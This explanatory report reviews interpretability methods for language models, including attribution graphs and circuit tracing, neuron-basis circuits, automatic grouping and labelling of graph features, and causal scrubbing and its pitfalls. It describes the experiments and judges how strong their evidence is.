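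Real graphs show a similar gap. On one prompt, a CLT with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. PLTs with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. So even in the CLT graph, 39% of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. Adding features reduces this share, but Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns.

The user then has to work out what the surviving features mean. Neuronpedia shows the whole graph next to the strongest inputs and outputs of the selected node. For a feature, it also shows the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The user can pin important nodes to a smaller diagram, label them, and combine similar ones into a supernode. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for "Digital" in the DAG prompt, each responding to the word in different contexts.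 Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so they grouped the three features into one supernode.

In Hanna and colleagues' saved graph for the Dallas prompt, 19 features make up five supernodes. Six features at the word "Dallas" have the label "Texas", and four at the final "is" have a label for capital cities. A person chose these groups and labels by interpreting the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways to group features, but none covered all the groupings they needed. Later tools try to solve this problem.

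On Neuronpedia, users can trace predictions by Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B without programming. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly published replications and extensions of the method there, so it is no longer used only by the laboratory that invented it.

### Changing Texas to California

To check the "Texas" label, Hanna and colleagues traced a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and found features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt, multiplying the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original activations. They made these changes in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the chosen features to take effect.

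| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | outside the top five | 30.3% |
| San | outside the top five | 11.2% |
| Texas | 4.1% | outside the top five |

(The published chart words the prompt slightly differently, as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so the percentages may belong to that version.)

The model answered "Sacramento" rather than "California", so its later steps evidently handled the inserted state much as they had handled Texas. This is good evidence that Gemma-2 2B can use an intermediate state to find the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on this route, because the multipliers push the features well outside their usual range and the experiment covers only one pair of cities.

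Hanna and colleagues also tried the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The model normally continued in Spanish. When they set the features for Spanish text to −2 times their usual values throughout, it switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for the Celtics. The error may be an accident of sampling, or the intervention may have changed more than the language.

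A CLT feature writes to many layers. If the model recomputed its MLP layers after a change to the feature, they could respond to the altered input and the effect might be counted twice. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching for the Dallas prompt. This method keeps the MLP outputs in the chosen layers at their original values, apart from the intended change, and the model computes normally only after those layers. In their own experiments, Ameisen and colleagues also held attention at its original values, so those tests cannot reveal effects on attention, which the graph also omits.

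### How closely the substitute resembles the model

The predictions can be quite specific. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

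Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. The graph is therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, though some of its predictions will be wrong.

A harder test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare all the effects that follow. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs match the original's outputs better but were worse at predicting the size of the effects, so a close match in outputs doesn't guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way.

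Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause much of the error in size. More broadly, they say they use the graphs to generate hypotheses about particular steps. On this view, researchers have to test those hypotheses in the original model before a graph should count as an explanation.

### From one prompt to many

The Dallas graph covers only one sentence, so it doesn't show whether Gemma finds the capital of Ohio in the same way, or even whether the Texas features have the same effect when the question is worded differently.

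Ameisen and colleagues' partial answer is to look at weights that stay the same on every prompt. The virtual weight V_{s→t} between two features is the source's decoder vectors multiplied by the target's encoder vector, counting only the direct route through the residual stream. Unfortunately, with millions of features sharing that stream, many pairs have large virtual weights although the two features are never active together. The team therefore weighted each connection by how often and how strongly the features occur together:

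V_{s→t} · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over many texts. This removed many meaningless connections from the list for a "say a game name" feature. It also raised some connections whose virtual weights were tiny, so the ranking now depends heavily on which features happen to occur together.

Restricting the subject matter worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense as steps in addition, and they generalised the graph for 36 + 59. But arithmetic is unusually regular, and virtual weights leave out everything that attention moves between tokens. Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for individual prompts into one coherent account of a task.

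### What the transcoders cost

Circuit-tracer needs fairly little computing power if somebody has already trained transcoders for the model. The library keeps the large decoder matrices on disk and loads them when necessary, so tracing Gemma-2 2B takes a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab provides for free. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. Their paper covers PLTs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and CLTs for two models of 1 and 2 billion. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a PyPI page for version 0.5.0 from a fork of the project, also lists PLTs for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

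Training takes the most compute, especially for CLTs, because every feature needs a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library for training CLTs and used it to train one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, this CLT has about 20 billion parameters, while the model it explains has about one billion. Training it would not fit comfortably on one GPU, so the library splits the features across GPUs and combines their outputs. Training on 300 million tokens of text took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

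Saving the model's activations for training is faster than recomputing them each time they are needed, but for this run they would have filled about 20 TB. CLT-Forge reduced this to around 4 TB by storing the activations at lower precision and compressing them, but this introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than Ameisen and colleagues' example scores of 0.61 and 0.80, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which CLT is better. CLT-Forge passes its finished transcoders to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs, so it also keeps attention frozen.

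Tracing takes even more computation when the input includes images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended circuit-tracer to Gemma-3-4B-it, which converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. They trained PLTs for about 60 hours on eight H100s. Computing the graph for a simple question about an image then took 20 minutes on one H100. For a graph with about 1,000 features, finding out what the features respond to took 20 GPU-hours, 60 times as much GPU time as computing the graph.

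Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features found with a picture of Earth, the later features and the output changed to match Earth. They also traced how the model miscounted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. Features for "hand" strongly activated a circuit for "five", while the features for "6" stayed as weak as those for unrelated numbers.

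Yang and colleagues ran these interventions in a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and judged the results by eye. Intervening in this substitute model is a weaker test than intervening in the original, because the two may respond differently. They also found it hard to tell which part of an image had activated a feature, and many near-duplicate visual features cluttered the graphs.

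### Plain neurons as an alternative

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too soon. Using the model's own neurons removes the need to train transcoders, and there are no error nodes because there is nothing to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues argue, in part, that earlier comparisons measured the wrong numbers. An MLP layer computes a long vector of neuron activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, then multiplies that vector by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier work often used the output's coordinates as the "neurons", but the matrix mixes the activations together, so there is little reason to expect a single output coordinate to mean anything. In Arora and colleagues' tests, circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made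 from the outputs.

They also replaced integrated gradients, a common method for scoring importance, with an alternative called RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which required ten backward passes in their experiments, while RelP requires only one. RelP holds fixed the attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function, much as a local replacement model does, and multiplies each activation by its effect on the output. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

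The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference when the others were mean-ablated. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token. This circuit was about as small as circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to reconstruct an activation from a few features.

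The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the preference. That is too many edges for a person to look through, though 200 neurons would be manageable.

It is also unclear whether neurons do as well as CLTs, because this benchmark compared neurons only with SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs beat neurons on all of their measures, but they first set weak neuron activations to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest comparison would have been to run the same tracing method on neurons without a cutoff.

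For their closest comparison with CLTs, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a version of the Dallas question. They sorted 23 neurons into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if it finds the answer in two steps. Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer. They also scaled one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 similar questions. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Because these changes in activation are much smaller than the tenfold increase in the California experiment, the result is more convincing evidence of what the neuron normally does.

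Like circuit-tracer's graphs, RelP keeps attention fixed, so it doesn't show how the attention patterns were computed. The neat groups also depend heavily on human selection. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and the automatic trace of the Dallas question still returned 257 neurons. They picked the 23 from these because the neurons' descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They say a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily without better ways to group and describe its parts.

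## Grouping and labelling the graph automatically

The Dallas trace, with 257 neurons, is a fairly small graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt to Gemma-2 2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites a figure of one to two researcher-hours to group and label one graph by hand. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

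Both papers try to automate this step, and so does *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the team that traced circuits of plain neurons. The three methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to group features.

### What makes two features alike

ADAG groups neurons by what activates them and what they do to the answer. For each neuron and prompt, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

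input attribution to token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to logit j = m · ∂logit_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and x_i is the vector for token i. The first list estimates how much of the activation comes from each token in the prompt, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the most likely answers. Arora and colleagues argue that the kind of evidence Neuronpedia shows, the texts that most activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, misses effects over longer distances. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

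To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists (a) and of their output lists (b), sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose "Dallas" activates two neurons in much the same way, so a = 0.9, but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, so b = −0.3. The harmonic mean gives 0, where a plain average would give 0.3, and this helps to keep neurons with opposite effects in separate clusters. ADAG averages s over all prompts in which both neurons appear and passes the results to a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, which was 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. Language models then describe each cluster's inputs and outputs and condense the descriptions into a short label.

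The profiles can fail to separate successive steps of reasoning. A neuron for Dallas and a neuron for Texas belong to different steps, but their profiles look alike because both neurons trace back to the token "Dallas" and promote "Austin". This probably explains why ADAG returned a single "Dallas Texas" cluster where the hand-made circuit had separate groups for the city and the state.

Probe prompting separates features by how they respond to new text. A language model picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo record where each feature responds most strongly in each probe, then apply fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is named after that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on words like "is" or "the" gets a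 name like "Say (Austin)", based on the nearest suitable content word. Other rules cover features that respond to several related words or diffusely to the whole sentence. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

One feature in layer 20 shows why the extra prompts are useful. On the Dallas prompt it responded only to the final "is", with an activation of 3.6. In a probe ending "for a state is the capital city", it reached 62.9 on the word before "capital". The rules therefore labelled it "Say (capital)", a label nobody could have inferred from the original prompt alone.

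Patel and colleagues rely on descriptions. GPT-5 mini reads five texts that strongly activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It proposes groups for the 50 most influential features.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, or leaves them out.
3. It merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

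This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40–80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585, while probe prompting takes 14–24 minutes per prompt on one modest GPU. But the cheaper method ignores each feature's layer and prompt position and all the graph's edges, so it discards most of what circuit-tracer calculated.

### Are the groups readable?

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups that people had made for 15 of circuit-tracer's example graphs. A language model also wrote a description of each group. Using that description, another call to a language model had to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group, or which five of ten texts activated it.

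| Groups | Found the member feature | Found the activating texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 50% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |

The automatic groups look much better than the human ones on the first test and about equal on the second. I would put more weight on the tie in the second column, because the first test favours the pipeline, which formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses. People also consider a feature's place in the graph, so they can reasonably group features whose descriptions differ.

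ADAG's clusters have no comparable human baseline. Arora and colleagues measured their quality with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when items are closer to their own cluster than to others. With 64 clusters, ADAG scored 0.19, compared with 0.02 for k-means, a simpler algorithm, on the same profiles. Almost none of the pairs of neurons that ADAG clustered together had completely opposite output effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means. These are real improvements, but 0.19 is still low, and the score is calculated from the same profiles that were used for clustering.

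The ADAG paper compares the system's descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. A language model predicted each group's profile from its description alone, and each description was scored by the correlation between the predicted and true profiles. For inputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 and the automatic ones 0.77. For outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the expert's 0.65, although ADAG could generate 20 candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

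ADAG's descriptions are good on average, but some are strange. One begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader". Another cluster is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another, perhaps because the model that wrote the labels was given example prompts for only one of them.

Arithmetic is a more serious problem for readability scores, because groups can score well even when their names don't describe how the model adds. A good annotation of an addition graph should show the separate paths that Ameisen and colleagues found for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups. A language model judged that only 12 of the names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups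 scored 87% on finding the member feature and 70% on finding the activating texts, both well above chance.

In its best-known result, the pipeline was tested on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing some city or landmark, and it produced a group for the intermediate place in 97. In two of the other three, the pipeline failed to group features that were present, and in the third the features were missing from the pruned graph. This is a very good recovery rate, but "Texas" is an easy step to name, because some features respond to the word itself and GPT-5 mini, which receives the prompt, can already link Dallas to Texas. The addition results suggest that the pipeline does much worse when the intermediate step is not an ordinary concept with a name.

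### Changing a whole group

All three teams intervened on at least some of their groups. Birardi and Paulo ran by far the most experiments. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", for example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis and added the features for Minnesota and Saint Paul from another graph. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the continuation, under fairly lenient text-matching rules. The model could recompute its attention during these runs, whereas the graph holds attention fixed.

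One baseline used random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer. Another used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

| Question | Labelled groups, fixed settings | Labelled groups, best settings | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
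| Founder of a product's company | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives 50.0% instead of 41.7% for founders.)

The difference between the first two columns is large because the team tried seven combinations of groups and many strengths for each pair, then kept the best result. The team also searched over strengths for the baselines, but not over combinations, so part of the advantage could come from having more attempts.

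A smaller experiment largely answers this objection. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states, using their own groups for the Dallas prompt or a person's. Their groups worked for 40 states and the person's for 38. When they shuffled the labels on the person's features and again tried all seven combinations, none of the states worked. Using the 100 most influential features without labels worked for six. So the labels pick out features with the right effect, at least in this graph.

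It is less clear that each group is a single causal unit. Many successful swaps include features that directly promote the new answer, and adding "Say (Austin)" features should produce "Austin" whether or not the model first represents Texas. Swapping only the state groups is a better test of the intermediate step, and it worked for 24.1% of pairs at the fixed settings. The automatic groups are probably larger than necessary. In the Austin experiment, they added an average of about 97 features per intervention, while the groups a person made did nearly as well with four.

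Some groups also have the wrong label. The team tried to redirect a question about Windows to Oculus, whose founder is Palmer Luckey, by adding the group labelled as the company. The model started talking about the Rift, an Oculus headset, so the features evidently represented the product more than the company or its founder.

Random features, used as a baseline, removed the original answer in 83.4% of the state swaps, nearly as often as the labelled groups did (92.8%), but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Simpler experiments that only check whether an intervention removes the original answer therefore give weak evidence that a label is right.

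Arora and colleagues used a gentler intervention, setting one cluster at a time to zero. Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and removing any one of 22 of the 25 clusters they list for this prompt left it between 94% and 98.5%. Removing "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", as expected if the model had identified the state but could no longer produce its capital. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But on the corresponding Los Angeles prompt, removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so that cluster can hold only part of what the model uses to identify the state.

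ADAG's labels were less reliable on a practical safety problem, a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous medical advice in 28% of unaltered runs. Removing a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what I would expect from the labels. Someone who relied on the labels would therefore have changed the model's behaviour in the wrong direction in two of these three cases. This may be because ADAG traced only the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on the whole reply.

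Patel and colleagues tested the groups for the intermediate state or country in their questions about capitals. Setting these groups to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them increased it, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong. The increase is more convincing, since random damage would rarely make a correct answer more likely. However, they report no comparison with random groups and no interventions on the addition graphs. None of the three teams ablated everything outside their groups to test whether the groups alone could reproduce the model's answer.

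### Searching 1,000 graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for mechanisms they had not thought to test. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages for which Gemma predicted the next word correctly but not too confidently. Annotating the graphs would cost about $50, or 5 cents each. GPT-5.4 rated every graph for signs of interesting computation, such as an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, or several answers competing in parallel. The team reviewed ten graphs by hand and found two worth presenting.

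One graph was for the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continued with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, which suggests that the model was processing them in parallel. The other graph was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Many active features related to rivers, although the prompt does not mention water. When the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

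Two out of 1,000 is a low yield, but a person could review ten graphs in a day or two. The team does not report checking a random sample of the other 990, so we don't know how many interesting graphs the rating step discarded. The addition results make this a concern because GPT-5.4 judged the graphs by their labels and would probably miss a mechanism that the labels failed to describe.

Patel and colleagues interpret the river features as a sign that Gemma was planning ahead. The features may instead have only helped to predict the next token, since "Fork" is a common word in river names. One way to start separating the two explanations would be to suppress the features only after Gemma had written "Fork" and check whether it still named a river.

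## Testing a whole explanation by resampling: causal scrubbing

The interventions on Texas features tested one or two labelled groups at a time. A full explanation covers what each important component computes and which earlier components supply its inputs. By leaving out the rest of the network, it also implies that the rest doesn't matter for this behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a way to test all of these claims in one experiment.

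An explanation implies which activations can be swapped for one another. Suppose a head only detects whether a sequence of brackets starts with an opening one. If a sequence does, replacing the head's activation with its activation on any other sequence that starts with an opening bracket should not make the model perform worse. Causal scrubbing makes as many such swaps as the explanation permits, all at once, and measures how much worse the model performs.

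### The algorithm

A hypothesis consists of three things, written (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computation graph. Researchers may redraw it, for example by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as it gives the same results on the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things people understand, such as "starts with an opening bracket".
- c matches each node of I to a different node of G and preserves the edges between them.

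Any part of G without a match in I is unimportant under the hypothesis. The researcher doesn't have to specify how an activation encodes a value, only which component carries which value. In simplified form, the algorithm works backwards from the output like this:

```
scrub(node, reference):
    if node is the input: return reference
    other = a random input
    for each parent of the network component matched to node:
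        if the parent has a match in the interpretation:
            new = a random input that gives the match the same value as reference
            activation[parent] = scrub(match, new)
        else:
            activation[parent] = the parent's activation on other
    return the component's output, computed from these activations
```

The last node usually computes the loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fits the correct answer. Averaging over many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss, which Redwood's team converts to a percentage:

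loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the ordinary loss, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The result can be below 0% or above 100%.

The test is severe because the recursion can give every path through the network its own inputs. One of Redwood Research's hypotheses combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The method uses resample ablation because Redwood wanted to know whether a component's usual variation carries information relevant to the task. Replacing activations with zeros or averages would instead test whether the model can do without that variation.

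### A correct and a wrong hypothesis

A toy network adapted from Redwood's illustration takes three digits from 0 to 7 as input and should output "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. Component A outputs 1 if the first digit is above 3, component B does the same for the second digit, and component C copies the third. The last step ignores C and outputs "yes" if A or B is 1.

The correct hypothesis describes A and B in this way and leaves out C. For the reference input (5, 2, 6), the algorithm may take A from (7, 0, 1), because 7, like 5, is above 3, and B from (1, 3, 4), because 3, like 2, is not above 3. It may take C from any input. The answer is still "yes", and no permitted swap can change it.

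Now suppose a researcher thinks that B detects whether the second digit is even. For the reference input (1, 6, 2), where the right answer is "yes", the algorithm may take B's value from (0, 2, 5), because its second digit is also even. B becomes 0, A is still 0, and the network wrongly outputs "no".

With all digits equally likely, half of the even digits and half of the odd ones are above 3, so the swap makes B equally likely to take either value. B affects the output only when A is 0, which happens half the time, and B is then wrong half the time, so the scrubbed network is wrong on 25% of inputs. Shuffling the answers gives an error rate of 37.5%, so the wrong hypothesis recovers (37.5 − 25) / 37.5, or 33%.

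| Hypothesis about B | Wrong answers | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Detects whether the second digit is above 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Detects whether the second digit is even | 25% | 33% |
| Is unimportant | 25% | 33% |

The 33% comes entirely from being right about A. A partial score doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong, but scrubbing the parts separately can help identify it.

### Balancing brackets

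Redwood's team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They had already worked out an explanation by other means, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner. A sequence that passes all these checks is balanced.

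An early version of the hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket and still recovered 88%. Equal counts and a correct first bracket often go together, so most of the swaps this version allowed were harmless. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the team could not have told from the 88% alone that a check was missing.

The team then specified how the heads get their information, which permits more swaps:

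| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, plus the inputs to 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus the inputs to 2.1 | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

Redwood Research called the claims "reasonably, but not completely, accurate". The results look weaker when compared with a simple baseline, which the team later acknowledged they should have included. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the model scrubbed under the full hypothesis. By my calculation, this program would recover 87% on the same scale.

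The scrubbed model's loss is so high partly because the model still assigns high probability to its wrong answers, which this loss penalizes heavily. It classified 82% of sequences correctly, compared with about 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis does capture something about how the model works. But the 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how high L_random is.

### Induction in a small language model

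The other study was about induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "urs" appears again later, "ley" is a good prediction. According to the usual account, a head in the first layer marks "ley" with the information that "urs" came before it. An induction head in the next layer then uses the later "urs" as a query, finds the marked position and copies "ley".

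*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on two heads of a two-layer model without MLP layers. The team used real web text and kept only positions where the last token was one for which induction often helps. On this study's scale, which differs from the bracket study's, 0% is the loss when both induction heads receive activations from unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the ordinary loss (0.160).

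The simple account did badly. Under it, the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and the keys come only from the head that looks at the previous token. Scrubbing one of these at a time recovered 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%. The team then revised the hypothesis several times:

| Change to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
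|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Include the average contributions of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead, describe three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 86% |
| Allow for words and punctuation where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89% |

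The fall from 91% to 86% was arguably progress, because the version that scored 91% exempted four heads from scrubbing, while the next version described three of them and scrubbed all four again. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the hypothesis specifies.

These experiments are the best argument for the method. Each failure gave the team a reason to look for missing information, and they found that induction heads depend on more than the standard two-step explanation describes. But they didn't find a fully readable explanation, even for a two-layer model.

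### What a high score can hide

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and the hypotheses covered all 24 possible orders. The correct order had no error after scrubbing, and neither did the order with x₀ and x₁ swapped, which gives the same intermediate sums. Orders that got more of the intermediate sums wrong generally had larger errors. So the method can distinguish different ways of computing the same answer when the hypothesis specifies the steps.

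Another program exposed a false positive. Its input was several digits followed by either 1 or −1. It added everything up and then mistakenly added 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that number at random:

| Last number | How often | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50% | 2 |
| Changes from 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
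| Changes from −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. This kind of cancellation can happen only in a program that makes mistakes, as language models often do, because swaps can't improve on perfect answers.

Redwood Research had already described a related problem. The IOI circuit contains Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the right answer. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing removes their effect, and the resulting gain can hide damage from another omission.

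As a remedy, the team proposed letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis wherever they would change the result most. In the comments on *Practical pitfalls*, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's authors, described a similar idea of choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. The critics agreed that this would avoid their main examples, but expected the worst case to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

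A more obvious fix would be to compare the model's output with the scrubbed output on each input. *Practical pitfalls* recommends looking at individual losses and reports that Redwood's researchers had begun to do so. But Redwood's researchers also defended using the average, arguing that an explanation of why a model does well on a dataset shouldn't have to reproduce random interference that doesn't affect its average performance.

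That defence is reasonable for questions about averages. It doesn't help explain why a model occasionally gives a dangerous answer, because an explanation can recover nearly all of the average loss and still miss those cases. Even an explanation that matches every output may be incomplete, since it may omit two components that cancel each other on every input.

A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is specific. *Practical pitfalls* gives the example of a program that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. For positive numbers, this is equivalent to checking whether x₀ > x₁, so a hypothesis with a single node for "x₀ > x₁" passes perfectly, although the program never makes that comparison. A Redwood author replied that the method can tell two sorting algorithms apart if the hypothesis breaks the sorting into steps. This is true, but the researcher has to include those steps, and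 including them doesn't raise the score.

In the extreme case, a hypothesis can give every node the entire input as its value. No two different inputs then count as equivalent, so the algorithm can't swap anything and the score is 100%. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* uses such an example to show that causal scrubbing accepts some explanations that other tests reject.

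The algorithm also has practical limits. It needs other inputs with exactly the same value, which may not exist for a detailed hypothesis. It can't swap activations between inputs when a continuous quantity is only approximately equal. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Redwood's researchers became less confident in the scores, and a few months later one wrote that it was unclear whether a low percentage meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with gaps. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the method's poor results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that an explanation of a small model for modular arithmetic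 had held up quite well. The disagreement is largely about scale, since Redwood's two studies both used tiny models.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the interpretation unchanged. An interchange intervention can also test whether a change has the predicted effect. The researcher runs the network on a base input and patches in one component's activation from a source input. They make the same replacement in the interpretation, then compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the outputs agree. The Texas and California experiment was similar in that a two-step account predicted a particular new answer, "Sacramento".

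This catches the hypothesis that gives every node the entire input. In the toy network, suppose the hypothesis is that A and B both carry all three digits and the last step reads the answer from A. Patching A from (0, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 6, 0) should then change the answer from "yes" to "no". But A was already 0 and B is still 1, so the network still answers "yes".

Interchange interventions are an application of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Its full condition requires a function τ that translates activations into the interpretation's values. In simplified notation, for every intervention i on the network,

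F_I(τ(i)) = τ(F_G(i))

where F_G and F_I give the values of all nodes in the network and in the interpretation. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then making it in the interpretation.

In practice, interchange interventions don't require researchers to write down τ, because the same pair of inputs specifies the replacement in both graphs. But this means researchers can compare only the final outputs. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing* points out that an interpretation can then contain invented steps that don't affect the answer. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness.

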